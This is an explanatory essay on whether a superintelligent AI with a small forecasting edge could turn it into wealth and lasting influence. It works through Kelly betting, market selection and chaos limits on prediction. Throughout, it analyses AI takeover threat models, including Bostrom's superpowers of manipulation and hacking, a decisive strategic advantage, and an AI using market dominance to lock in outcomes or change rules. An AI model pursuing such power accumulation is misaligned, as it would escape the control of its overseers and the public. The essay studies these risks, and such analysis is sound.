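# Whether a superintelligent AI with a small foresight advantage in finance, politics or technology could shape long-term outcomes

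## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some argue that an AI that predicts markets, politics or technology slightly better than its rivals could turn that accuracy into money, use the money to gain a stronger position, and eventually have lasting influence over the future. Critics answer that uncertainty, competition and luck would outweigh so small an advantage. The dispute is part of the study of risks from advanced AI, but much of the evidence comes from finance, statistics and the long record of human forecasting, most of which has been poor.

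In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field that matters. A forecasting edge is the amount by which one agent's probabilities are more accurate than those of its rivals or the market price. Even a superintelligent AI might have only a small edge. It could be far better than any person at mathematics but only slightly better at predicting an election, if much of what decides the election isn't in any data that anyone could have at the time. The part of forecasting error that no available information or skill could remove is called irreducible uncertainty. The claim is that the improvement still possible within this limit might be enough to shape long-term outcomes.

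### Three examples

Two investment funds start with the same amount of money. One earns 7% a year, and the other, whose AI judges companies slightly better, earns 8%. After 50 years the second fund has about 1.6 times as much money as the first. If the funds started large, the difference is a lot of money, but it is far from control of the world, so the argument also depends on its later steps.

In politics, a party might have one month and a limited budget left before an election. Its AI estimates the close races a few points more accurately than the other side's analysts, so the party wastes less money on seats it is already sure to win or lose, and it wins two more seats than it otherwise would have. In an evenly split legislature, two seats can decide which party writes the laws, including election laws.

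In technology, a manufacturer has to commit to one of three battery designs before anyone knows which will work. Its rivals guess and are right a third of the time, while its AI picks the right design 40% of the time. Over many such choices, the manufacturer ends up with more of the patents and factories, and other firms start building to its standards.

### How to measure a small edge

A forecast here means a probability, such as a 65% chance that a party will win. A single result can hardly prove such a forecast right or wrong, so researchers score forecasters over many questions, often with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some papers use a version that runs from 0 to 2, and halving their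 figures puts them on the 0 to 1 scale.

Take an event whose true chance, given everything anyone could know, is 60%. A perfectly informed forecaster says 60%. That earns a score of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A rival who is off by 5 points says 65%. The rival's two possible scores are 0.1225 and 0.4225, and the expected score is 0.2425. Being off by 5 points costs 0.0025, which is just 0.05 squared. For any true chance *p* and stated probability *q*:

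expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty, which is the same for every forecaster. Skill can reduce only the second term, which in this example is about a hundredth the size of the first. The less accurate forecaster gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. It would take roughly 1,500 independent questions of this kind before the informed forecaster's expected lead was two standard errors above zero.

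The same 5-point advantage can still make money, even if it barely shows in a table of scores. Suppose a prediction market prices a contract at 65 cents, and the contract pays one dollar if the event happens. If the informed forecaster knows the contract is worth 60 cents on average, they can sell it at the market price and make an average of 5 cents per contract before fees.

Nobody knows how large a very good AI's forecasting advantage might be. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a rough guess in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. If skilled human forecasters have left a market at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, he guesses that the best possible AI would, on average, estimate a probability between 54% and 62%. He allows that the true figure could be totally different.

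### Where the claim comes from

The sixth chapter of Bostrom's book names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to that chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing, the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, is closest to foresight. Bostrom defines all six relative to other agents nearby, so an AI loses a superpower if its rivals catch up.

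His wider argument goes further than the claim about a small edge. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review that breaks the book into numbered premises, describes the argument as starting with the arrival of a superintelligence within decades or centuries and ending with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to allow one actor to dominate the world. The small-edge claim assumes only that an AI is slightly ahead at forecasting, and it requires the AI's influence to last but not to amount to domination.

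The connection between intelligence and forecasting comes from Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which responds to critics such as the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence had argued that uncertainty grows as one looks further ahead, until more computing power stops helping, and that a limit on prediction would therefore limit intelligence.

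In a later manuscript of the same paper, revised for publication in 2017, Sotala accepts that intelligence and prediction are linked. He starts from a standard definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and interprets this in terms of prediction. On this reading, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn from few observations which of its actions will bring the most reward. He also accepts that there is a limit to prediction, but denies that people are anywhere near it.

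His first reason is that human intelligence is limited by the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals, and none of these is related to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful. It would be a strange coincidence if the two limits were the same. Second, people's mental simulations seem to involve only about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models already handle thousands of variables. Third, an AI could pursue many lines of research on one question at once and pool the results.

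His best evidence comes from human forecasters. The top participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, became known as superforecasters. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. At the end of the first year, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.125 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the others had 0.185. That gap is 24 times the loss in the worked example above, so ordinary forecasters were clearly not at the limit. The comparison doesn't show whether superforecasters are at the limit.

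Sotala then argues that an AI could act as a strong player does in most games, responding to each new position better than the opponent without having worked out the win from the first move. No AI could draw up one plan that covers every contingency. It could respond to shocks in the same way, without having foreseen them. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee attacks like those of September 11, 2001, but once such an attack has happened they can forecast a good deal of what follows, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

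In the preprint, Sotala concludes that an AI takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. In the revision, Sotala calls the size of the AI's predictive edge unclear and concludes only that there is a reasonable chance AI would substantially outperform people in many fields.

The last step is from small advantages to large consequences. The writer Gwern Branwen defends it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that hard problems will keep AI weak. He rejects each step of the argument that the best agent can do only slightly better than the next best on hard problems, that slightly better performance earns only slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences. A horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second still takes the prize. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage,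 because its whole profit margin is only a few percent of revenue.

Advantages also accumulate. Gwern calculates that a chess program expected to win 94% of its games against the world's best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The arithmetic is right, but a 94% win rate is not a small advantage to begin with.

### The five links

None of these writers argues for the whole claim that a small foresight advantage could shape long-term outcomes. Sotala mostly discusses whether AI could predict better, Gwern discusses what small advantages are worth, and Bostrom discusses how an AI could gain control of the world but assumes it starts with a large lead. Together, their arguments form a chain of five steps.

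1. The edge exists. The AI's probabilities are more accurate than its rivals' or the market's, on questions that somebody can act on.
2. The edge can be turned into resources. Someone has to take the other side of the bet, or hand the AI a decision to make. How much the edge earns depends on its breadth, the number of independent decisions to which the AI can apply it in a given time, and on capacity, the amount of money a trading strategy can use before its own trades remove the profit.
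3. Those resources grow faster than rivals' resources. Getting richer does not help much if everyone else is getting richer at the same rate. Rivals can also copy a winning method, and a run of bad luck can wipe out a good forecaster who bets too much.
4. The resources buy influence that lasts. Heirs divide fortunes, voters throw parties out, and newcomers overtake dominant firms. Influence over the long term needs some degree of lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change for a long time.
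5. The influence pushes the future in the intended direction.

The claim depends on all five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The steps also require different kinds of evidence. For example, a forecasting contest can help test whether the foresight advantage exists, but not whether a fortune will still matter in a century.

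### Changing the future and steering it

The fifth link, from changing the future to getting the future the AI wants, is easy to take for granted because everyone changes the future. In a passage that Sotala quotes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They answer that it would surely have been very different, but ask whether anyone can know how. The tiny events that settled those three conceptions changed the world enormously without steering it toward any goal. Evidence that small causes can have huge effects therefore supports the idea that an AI could alter history, but it doesn't support the idea that the AI would get what it wanted, and if anything counts against it.

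Steering outcomes requires causal forecasts, which predict what an action would bring about rather than what tends to accompany it. Suppose that candidates who run a certain advertisement usually win. Knowing this helps someone betting on the election. It may not help a candidate decide whether to run the advertisement, because perhaps only well-funded candidates can afford it and they win because of their funding. An AI could be excellent at predicting who will win an election but mediocre at predicting how an advertisement would change the result.

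The AI could also steer in two ways. It could give a single push now and rely on a forecast that reaches all the way to the goal, or it could keep correcting course, as Sotala's game player does. Correcting course requires much less foresight, only a decent short-range forecast each time, but it depends more on the fourth link because the AI has to stay in a position to make corrections against opponents who are making their own.

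### An edge over whom?

This claim should be tested by comparing AI with people who use AI tools, though such comparisons often assume that people work alone. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman propose a contest between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI might easily beat an unaided executive but have almost no edge over one with AI help. Only an edge over the aided executive earns anything, because rivals will use whatever tools they can get, and market prices already reflect traders' use of their tools.

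Sotala also noticed this problem. He writes that by the time a general AI exists, many narrower AI systems will exist as well, and people could use some of them to detect and counter it. He left the question outside the scope of his paper, but it already applies to forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes paying $8 for an AI forecast that drew on 212 sources and took five minutes. His rivals could have bought the same forecast, and he places the system that produced it in a field roughly level with the best human forecasters.

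### Who accepts the claim

Gwern accepts that small advantages have large consequences, and Sotala thinks substantially better prediction is possible. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people. Barak and Edelman, however, argue that greater skill helps less and less as the horizon lengthens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that trained people forecasting geopolitical events are already close to the irreducible error. Both objections are mainly about whether an edge is possible, so a reader could reject them and still suspect that the profits from an edge would run out, or that nothing bought with them would last.

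## Mathematical models of how a small edge accumulates

If an AI forecasts slightly better than its rivals, how fast could it turn that edge into wealth, and how often would bad luck still leave it behind? Much of the mathematics goes back to Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), a short paper about a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before they become common knowledge. Some of the messages are wrong, so the gambler has to decide how much to bet on each one.

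### Kelly betting

In a bet at even odds, a winner gains the amount staked. If a gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth on each bet and wins with probability *p*, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*.

Staking everything on each bet produces the highest average fortune. With *p* = 0.51, the average grows by 2% a bet and reaches 7.2 times the starting sum after 100 bets. But a single loss wipes the gambler out, and the chance of winning all 100 bets is about 6 in 10³⁰. The average is high only because a gambler who won them all would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ times the starting sum.

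Kelly's gambler maximizes long-run growth instead. Wealth multiplies from bet to bet, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the quantity to maximize is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth:

growth per bet = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is largest where *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. Kelly betting means staking this share of one's wealth, the share that gives the fastest long-run growth for a given forecasting edge. With that stake, the formula becomes

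growth per bet = *p* ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)

The right-hand side is the relative entropy between the true probability, *p*, and the market's probability, here 0.5. It measures how much more surprising events are, on average, to someone who believes the market's odds than to someone who knows the true odds. If the market is right, the relative entropy is zero and the gambler has nothing to gain.

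Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes this share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. The growth formula also works at other odds, with the market's probability in place of 0.5. In the earlier example, a contract worth 60 cents cost 65, so the informed forecaster should put about 7.7% of their money on the event not happening. Their wealth then grows by about half a percent per bet.

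Near even odds, growth is roughly 2(*p* − 0.5)², or twice the market's excess Brier score. Halving the edge therefore cuts growth to a quarter.

### What 51% and 55% are worth

A bettor who wins 51% of the time should stake 2% of their wealth. Expected log growth is then about 0.0002 per bet, and the standard deviation due to luck is about 0.02, a hundred times larger. Total expected growth rises in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation rises only with the square root of that number, so the two are equal after 10,000 bets.

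The table gives the median fortune as a multiple of the starting sum, and the chance that the bettor has less than they started with.

| Bets | Median at 51% | Chance of being behind | Median at 55% | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 46% | 1.65 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 38% | 150 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 16% | about 6 × 10²¹ | under 0.0001% |

At 55% the stake is 10% and growth is about 0.005 per bet, so an edge five times as large produces 25 times the growth. The last figure in the 55% column is impossible, because one dollar would become far more money than exists. Something outside the formula has to stop the growth long before then.

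The bettor also has to know how large the edge is. Suppose the true chance of winning is 51%, but an overconfident bettor believes it is 52% and stakes 4% of their money on each bet. Long-run growth falls to zero. At a stake of 6%, the bettor loses about 0.06% per bet, and the median fortune after 10,000 bets is about 0.2% of the starting sum, even though each bet still has a 51% chance of winning. Betting too little does much less harm, since a 1% stake still earns three quarters of the maximum growth. But a 51% record is two standard errors above 50% only after about 10,000 bets, and the edge may have changed by then.

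The general rule behind these numbers is that a wrong forecast reduces a bettor's growth by the relative entropy between the true odds and the forecast. Growth is therefore the market's error minus the bettor's error, so an AI can grow its wealth without knowing the true odds, as long as its forecast is less wrong than the market price. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) uses this rule in a theory of how much a trader with limited computing power can learn from a market.

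### Breadth can make up for accuracy

In 1989 the finance researcher Richard Grinold published a formula for what breadth, the number of independent decisions, is worth to an investor. Investors call it the fundamental law of active management:

performance = skill × √breadth

Performance here is an investor's extra return over a benchmark, divided by how much that extra return varies. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and results. For even-odds bets, this correlation is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of winning, so it is 0.02 for a bettor who wins 51% of the time and 0.1 for one who wins 55%.

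These are realistic numbers for professionals. According to the CFA Institute Research Foundation's *The Future of Investment Management* (2018), a correlation of 0.1 is great for a stock picker. A performance ratio of 1 puts a manager in the top tenth and gives an 84% chance of beating the benchmark in any year. Kelly bettors with the same ratio are behind more often because they take much more risk. Noguer i Alonso calculates that a trader who makes one independent bet a day needs about 0.026 bits of information a day to reach a ratio of 3. At even odds, that means winning about 59% of the time.

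With a 55% win rate, an investor needs 100 independent decisions a year to reach a ratio of 1. With a 51% win rate, an investor needs 2,500, or about ten every trading day. Few human investors could sustain that pace, but software could. If 100 copies of the AI each made 2,500 decisions a year on separate questions with a 51% win rate, the ratio would be 10.

Increasing skill still helps more than increasing breadth by the same proportion, because doubling performance takes twice the skill or four times the breadth. But irreducible uncertainty might make it impossible to double skill by raising accuracy from 51% to 52%, whereas running four times as many copies mainly requires money for computers. Speed and copying could therefore matter more than accuracy for an AI that already predicts almost as accurately as possible.

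By the same formula, a small edge would add up to little in politics, where big choices are rare. A party might face ten big two-way choices in a decade, such as which leader to pick or whether to join a coalition. If its AI is right 51% of the time, it will make 5.1 good choices on average, compared with 5 for a coin toss. The standard deviation is about 1.6, so the difference would be too small to notice. Over 10,000 choices, the AI would make 100 more good ones than the coin on average, with a standard deviation of 50.

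Compounding is also weaker in politics. Kelly described a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar every week, and his winnings will grow linearly, not exponentially. A campaign with a fixed budget for each election is in a similar position unless winning brings it more money or power for the next one.

A forecasting edge could add up over the many small decisions in political work, such as which voters to phone, but only if somebody acts on the forecasts. Investment textbooks allow for this with a "transfer coefficient", which measures how much of a forecaster's information gets into the portfolio. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* points out that policy or regulation may put everything except skill beyond the investor's control. An AI adviser to a government would have the same problem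 whenever ministers ignored its advice.

### When more bets add little

Spreading a small edge across 10,000 decisions reduces risk less if their outcomes are correlated. CFA Institute Research Foundation gives a formula for the risk that remains when investments are equally risky and every pair has the same correlation. The formula implies that, at a correlation of 0.1, no number of bets can reduce risk more than ten independent bets would. Forecasts for 400 legislative seats might be equivalent to very few independent forecasts, since a national swing moves most of the seats together. Copies of an AI trained on the same data are also likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

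Skill may also fall as breadth rises. A trading program can make more trades if it acts on weaker signals, but as *Quant 4.0* (2023) notes, more of those signals will be false. Michaud, Esch and Michaud, who run an asset-management firm, make this objection most forcefully in *Estimation Error and the “Fundamental Law of Active Management”* (2019). Defenders of the law compare an investor to a casino, which makes money by repeating a small edge over many spins of the roulette wheel. Michaud and colleagues reply that a casino's edge is known, constant and always positive, whereas an investor's edge is unstable and may be negative without the investor knowing it.

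In an earlier simulation by the researchers Jobson and Korkie, a "referee" knew the true average returns and risks of 20 stocks, while the players saw only five years of simulated monthly returns and chose the portfolios that looked best. On average, these portfolios achieved a quarter of the best possible performance, and putting the same amount in every stock did much better.

One of their examples is an analyst who is told to cover twice as many stocks and has less time for each. An AI that can run more copies of itself doesn't have that problem, but it would still have to estimate its edge from limited data, because faster computers don't produce more years of market history.

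### Market selection

Kelly's gambler bets against an outside bookmaker who never runs out of money. In a closed market, one trader's winnings are other traders' losses, and as the winner gets richer, their trades influence the price more. When this process moves wealth towards traders with more accurate beliefs, economists call it market selection.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that if traders value the future equally and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately eventually drive those who predict inaccurately out of the market.

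*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives an example of how this works. In each period an event either happens or doesn't. Every trader invests the same fraction of their wealth, split between a contract that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't, in proportion to the probability they assign to each outcome. The price of each contract is then the average of the probabilities traders assign to that outcome, weighted by their wealth.

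After each result, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that result. If one trader gives an event a 51% chance and the other gives it 50%, the first gains 2% relative to the second when it happens and loses 2% when it doesn't. Bayes' rule updates confidence in competing hypotheses in the same way. If a trader knows the true probability, that trader's share of the wealth approaches 100%.

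Suppose a trader starts with 0.01% of the market's wealth and knows that the true chance of each event they bet on is 51%, while all rivals put it at 50%. To own half the market's wealth, the trader must raise the ratio of their wealth to the rivals' combined wealth from 1/9,999 to 1, which raises its natural logarithm by about 9.21. The logarithm rises by about 0.0002 per bet on average, so this takes about 46,000 independent bets. If the true chance is 55%, it takes about 1,840.

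At one bet per trading day, those numbers of bets would take about 183 years and 7 years. With 100 independent bets a day, the 51% trader would need less than two years. Starting with a hundred times as much wealth, or 1% of the market, would only halve the number of bets needed, to about 23,000. The outcome also depends heavily on luck. After 46,000 bets, the 51% trader has about a one-in-six chance of owning less than 1.4% of the market, and the same chance of owning more than 98.6%.

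### Saving, missing markets and limits on bets

The theorem depends on traders saving equally. Blume and Easley rank traders by a "survival index", the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (how much they value the future) minus the relative entropy between the truth and their beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything.

For a trader who is right 51% of the time, the accuracy term is only 0.0002 per bet. If the trader bets once a day, this advantage disappears when its owners withdraw about 5% more of its wealth each year than its rivals' owners do. An AI fund has to pay for chips and electricity, and its investors will expect dividends. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a related result about firms. The policy that maximizes expected payments to owners limits how much money stays in the business, so a string of losses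 can bankrupt even a well-run firm.

An AI could also gain by saving more. A trader with no forecasting edge who each year spent 5 percentage points less of their wealth than everyone else would increase their share of total wealth as quickly as the trader who makes one bet a day and wins 51% of the time.

The theorem also requires complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome at every date. Real markets are incomplete. Nobody sells contracts, for example, on which country will lead in fusion power in 2070. In incomplete markets, traders with less accurate beliefs can end up with the wealth. In an example that Blume and Easley describe, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Rational traders see little reason to save at that price and spend more now, while the optimists keep saving and end up with the wealth.

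Wealth grows exponentially in Kelly's model because the stake grows with it, but large trades move prices against the trader, which limits how much an AI can usefully stake. If that limit is $1 million per bet at even odds, a 51% win rate earns an average of $20,000 per bet, however rich the AI becomes. After 10,000 bets, the average total is $200 million, which is a large profit but far from enough to control a market. A fee of two cents per dollar staked can cancel even that profit.

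### Rivals who learn

In the 46,000-bet calculation, the rivals never change their 50% forecast. If the bets were all on the same kind of event, anyone who kept count would have good evidence of the 51% rate after 10,000 results, long before the better forecaster owned half the market. Counting helps less if every bet is on a different question, but rivals could still copy the AI's methods or watch how prices move.

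Prices might reveal everything the AI knows, and Blume and Easley explain that superior information then gives no advantage. They also mention a model in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders survive. Learning from prices can even make the market more accurate than any of its members, according to *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, so the best forecaster in such a market would have no edge over the price.

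Noguer i Alonso models how an edge disappears as rivals get more computing power. He assumes that the information still hidden from the market shrinks exponentially as the market's computing power rises. If that power grows steadily, the edge has a fixed half-life, which depends on how much computing it takes to find the same pattern, not on how strong the edge was at the start.

If the edge decays with a half-life, the total gain is limited. Suppose the 55% trader makes one bet per trading day and rivals halve the trader's growth rate every two years. Logarithmic growth starts at about 1.26 a year and totals at most about 3.6, so a trader who begins with 0.01% of the market's wealth ends with about 0.4%. To approach half the market before the edge runs out, the trader would need about 640 independent bets a year instead of 252. A fairly ordinary difference in the number of independent bets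 can therefore determine whether a temporary edge leads to a modest fortune or a dominant one.

### When less accurate traders win

Some less accurate traders get rich by taking too much risk. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modeled traders who misjudge how much returns vary. Such traders can earn higher average returns than rational investors, and the probability that they eventually own a large share of all wealth is close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more. But the model assumes that their trades don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if these traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational traders might profit from those mistakes.

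Luck is harder to rule out as the explanation for success when there are many rivals. If a million people guess at random and stake 2% of their money on each even-odds bet, the luckiest will have roughly 2,000 times their starting money after 10,000 bets. A forecaster who stakes the same share and is right 51% of the time will have a median of 7.4 times the starting money. It takes nearly 60,000 bets for that forecaster's median to pass the luckiest guesser. Until well into that period, a list of the richest traders would consist mostly of guessers.

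Skilled traders eventually win against a finite crowd, but *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) shows that they can lose permanently when there is a continuum of traders with different beliefs. The paper's example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same color. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn before every draw, so they know the exact odds. Each unskilled trader picks a fixed probability of red, and together their choices cover every possible value.

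Over time, the share of red balls settles near a value that nobody could have known at the start, but that a few unskilled traders happened to believe in all along. If the traders are also not very averse to risk, the unskilled group saves more than the skilled group, because each unskilled trader expects high returns on the outcomes they believe in. The skilled traders then lose all their wealth to the unskilled traders whose beliefs happened to be right. Prices still become accurate, so a market can be well informed even if its best forecasters don't get rich.

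Massari's result requires an infinite variety of beliefs, which no real market has. He also lists failures of market selection under more ordinary conditions, including an economy that grows without limit. Sandroni's theorem and its extensions apply to economies whose total resources have an upper limit.

The outcome would be different if several AI companies had nearly equal forecasting systems. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley examine traders who tie for the highest survival index but hold different beliefs. Wealth keeps shifting among them, and each trader with sufficiently distinctive beliefs owns nearly everything for some fraction of the time and almost nothing for another fraction. One AI could therefore dominate a market without any edge over its closest rival, and could later lose that position through bad luck unless it had used its dominance to change the rules.

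### When wealth improves the edge

All these calculations keep the AI's accuracy fixed, but money can buy better data and more computing power. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, shows that richer traders have more reason to pay for information because they have more money to invest using it. They therefore tend to forecast better, and their trades also affect the price more. If the AI's profits improve its forecasts in this way, an early lead could grow faster than Kelly's formula predicts.

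Whether a small edge accumulates depends on how much better an AI gets for each dollar it reinvests. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats a broader version of this problem, in which an AI reinvests its gains in its own intelligence. Progress fades out if each improvement leads to a smaller one, and keeps growing if each leads to a slightly larger one.

He illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, while warning that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. For a forecasting AI, the delay is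 the time between making a profit and turning it into a better forecaster. That could be minutes if the AI can rent more computers, or years if it has to build a chip factory.

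## Mathematical limits on prediction and the replies to them

A trader who wins 51% of bets about tomorrow may have no edge on questions about next year. Wealth can compound only where somebody can forecast, and in some systems chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however intelligent they are.

### How small errors grow

A chaotic system can follow exact rules and still be unpredictable, because tiny differences in its starting state grow very quickly. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a ball bouncing among three disks, 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, on a frictionless pinball table. A small difference in where the ball hits one disk changes the angle at which it leaves, and grows at least fivefold by the time the ball reaches the next disk.

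An initial error the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the quantum limit is much finer, roughly 10⁻¹⁷ meters, but measuring ten million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

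The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecaster can still beat a simple baseline, such as the historical average. Suppose an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *T* days. After *t* days its size is *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, *E*. Setting the two equal and taking base-2 logarithms gives:

forecast horizon = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

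Weather is the standard example. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes a 1972 talk in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that errors in forecasting storm systems tend to double about every three days. If errors double at that rate, better measurements would have the following effects.

| Initial error | Extra doubling times | Extra forecast horizon |
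|---|---|---|
| 5% smaller | 0.07 | 5 hours |
| Half as large | 1 | 3 days |
| A thousandth as large | 10 | 30 days |
| A millionth as large | 20 | 60 days |

The 2020 paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* found the same pattern in a simple equation where each new value is the square of the last one, minus 1.9. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extended the prediction horizon only from 49 steps to 74.

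A small advantage in measurement therefore lets a machine predict only slightly further ahead, but even that can be very valuable. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* also points out that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading.

In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the formula assuming that errors are small and the system's motion stays within bounds. According to *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, the fastest rate of error growth may be irrelevant to the prediction horizon if a system has fast and slow parts and the initial error is not tiny.

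The forecast horizon also varies from day to day. Meteorologists typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and if the results stay close together, they know the weather is unusually predictable. An AI could use the same method to decide whether to bet or wait.

### A horizon that better data cannot extend

According to the formula, data a thousand times better would extend weather forecasts by a month. Lorenz had argued in 1969 that the real gain would be much smaller, because the errors left in finer data are smaller in scale and grow faster. Errors in individual clouds double faster than errors in the storm that contains them, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still.

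Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller features. If errors in those features double twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the width again adds 1.75 days, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the total approaches 14 days but never passes it. In such a system the horizon is finite unless the data are perfect. In Lorenz's own model, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest weather patterns for a few weeks.

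It is less certain that the real atmosphere works this way. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *The real butterfly effect* reports supporting evidence from simulations and actual weather forecasts, but that evidence concerns disturbances that are small compared with weather systems.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) think the two-week limit is too short. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, they adjusted the starting data that GraphCast, an AI weather model, used for dates in 2020 so that its forecasts better matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, but they cut the average forecast error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of cases they adjusted over a longer period, forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days.

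No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they depended on knowing the outcome. They helped another AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error after four days by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gain therefore probably came from canceling GraphCast's own mistakes. The experiment is evidence that large weather patterns may be predictable for more than two weeks, but it doesn't provide a method for predicting them that far ahead.

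AI has improved real forecasts too. Models trained on about 40 years of weather data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures for forecasts of up to two weeks, although an earlier estimate put the data needed at about 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that these models do well partly because their training data omit small, fast features. The models learn how those features affect larger patterns on average, without reproducing the rapid error growth the features cause.

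The researchers compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with one-hour steps showed more of the rapid error growth and made useful forecasts for only two days. Taking 24 times as many steps may also have added errors, but the team found a similar trade-off in a simpler simulated system, where models trained on complete data forecast the large patterns about seven times worse than models trained on coarse data.

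*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI weather models also poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. This makes the 27-day result harder to interpret, because GraphCast lacks the process thought to limit prediction. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, so small errors may affect large patterns less than Lorenz thought.

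The limit on prediction may be real, but people have badly misjudged how much can be predicted within it. The equations governing elections and technology are unknown, so anyone who claims to know how much of their uncertainty is irreducible should be much less confident than a meteorologist making the same claim about the weather.

### What chaos leaves predictable

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this mathematics to an AI with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such an AI could not measure anything perfectly, so chaos would limit its forecasts. At some tasks it would do little better than people, because the tasks are too hard for anyone to do well. Any limits on this AI would also apply to weaker ones.

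An AI could still predict a lot within the limits the argument sets. Anyone with past records can give a good estimate of the average July temperature in Paris, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular afternoon next year. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting center, can predict months ahead the monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

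In harder cases, the averages themselves change unpredictably, or a system can settle into any one of several long-run patterns depending on how it started. Politics may be one of these cases. For example, a century of election results may be a poor guide to elections after a revolution.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the human brain might make people harder to manipulate. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and an AI that can't predict a person's responses would find it harder to control that person precisely for a long time. But Heninger and Johnson say it is unknown whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

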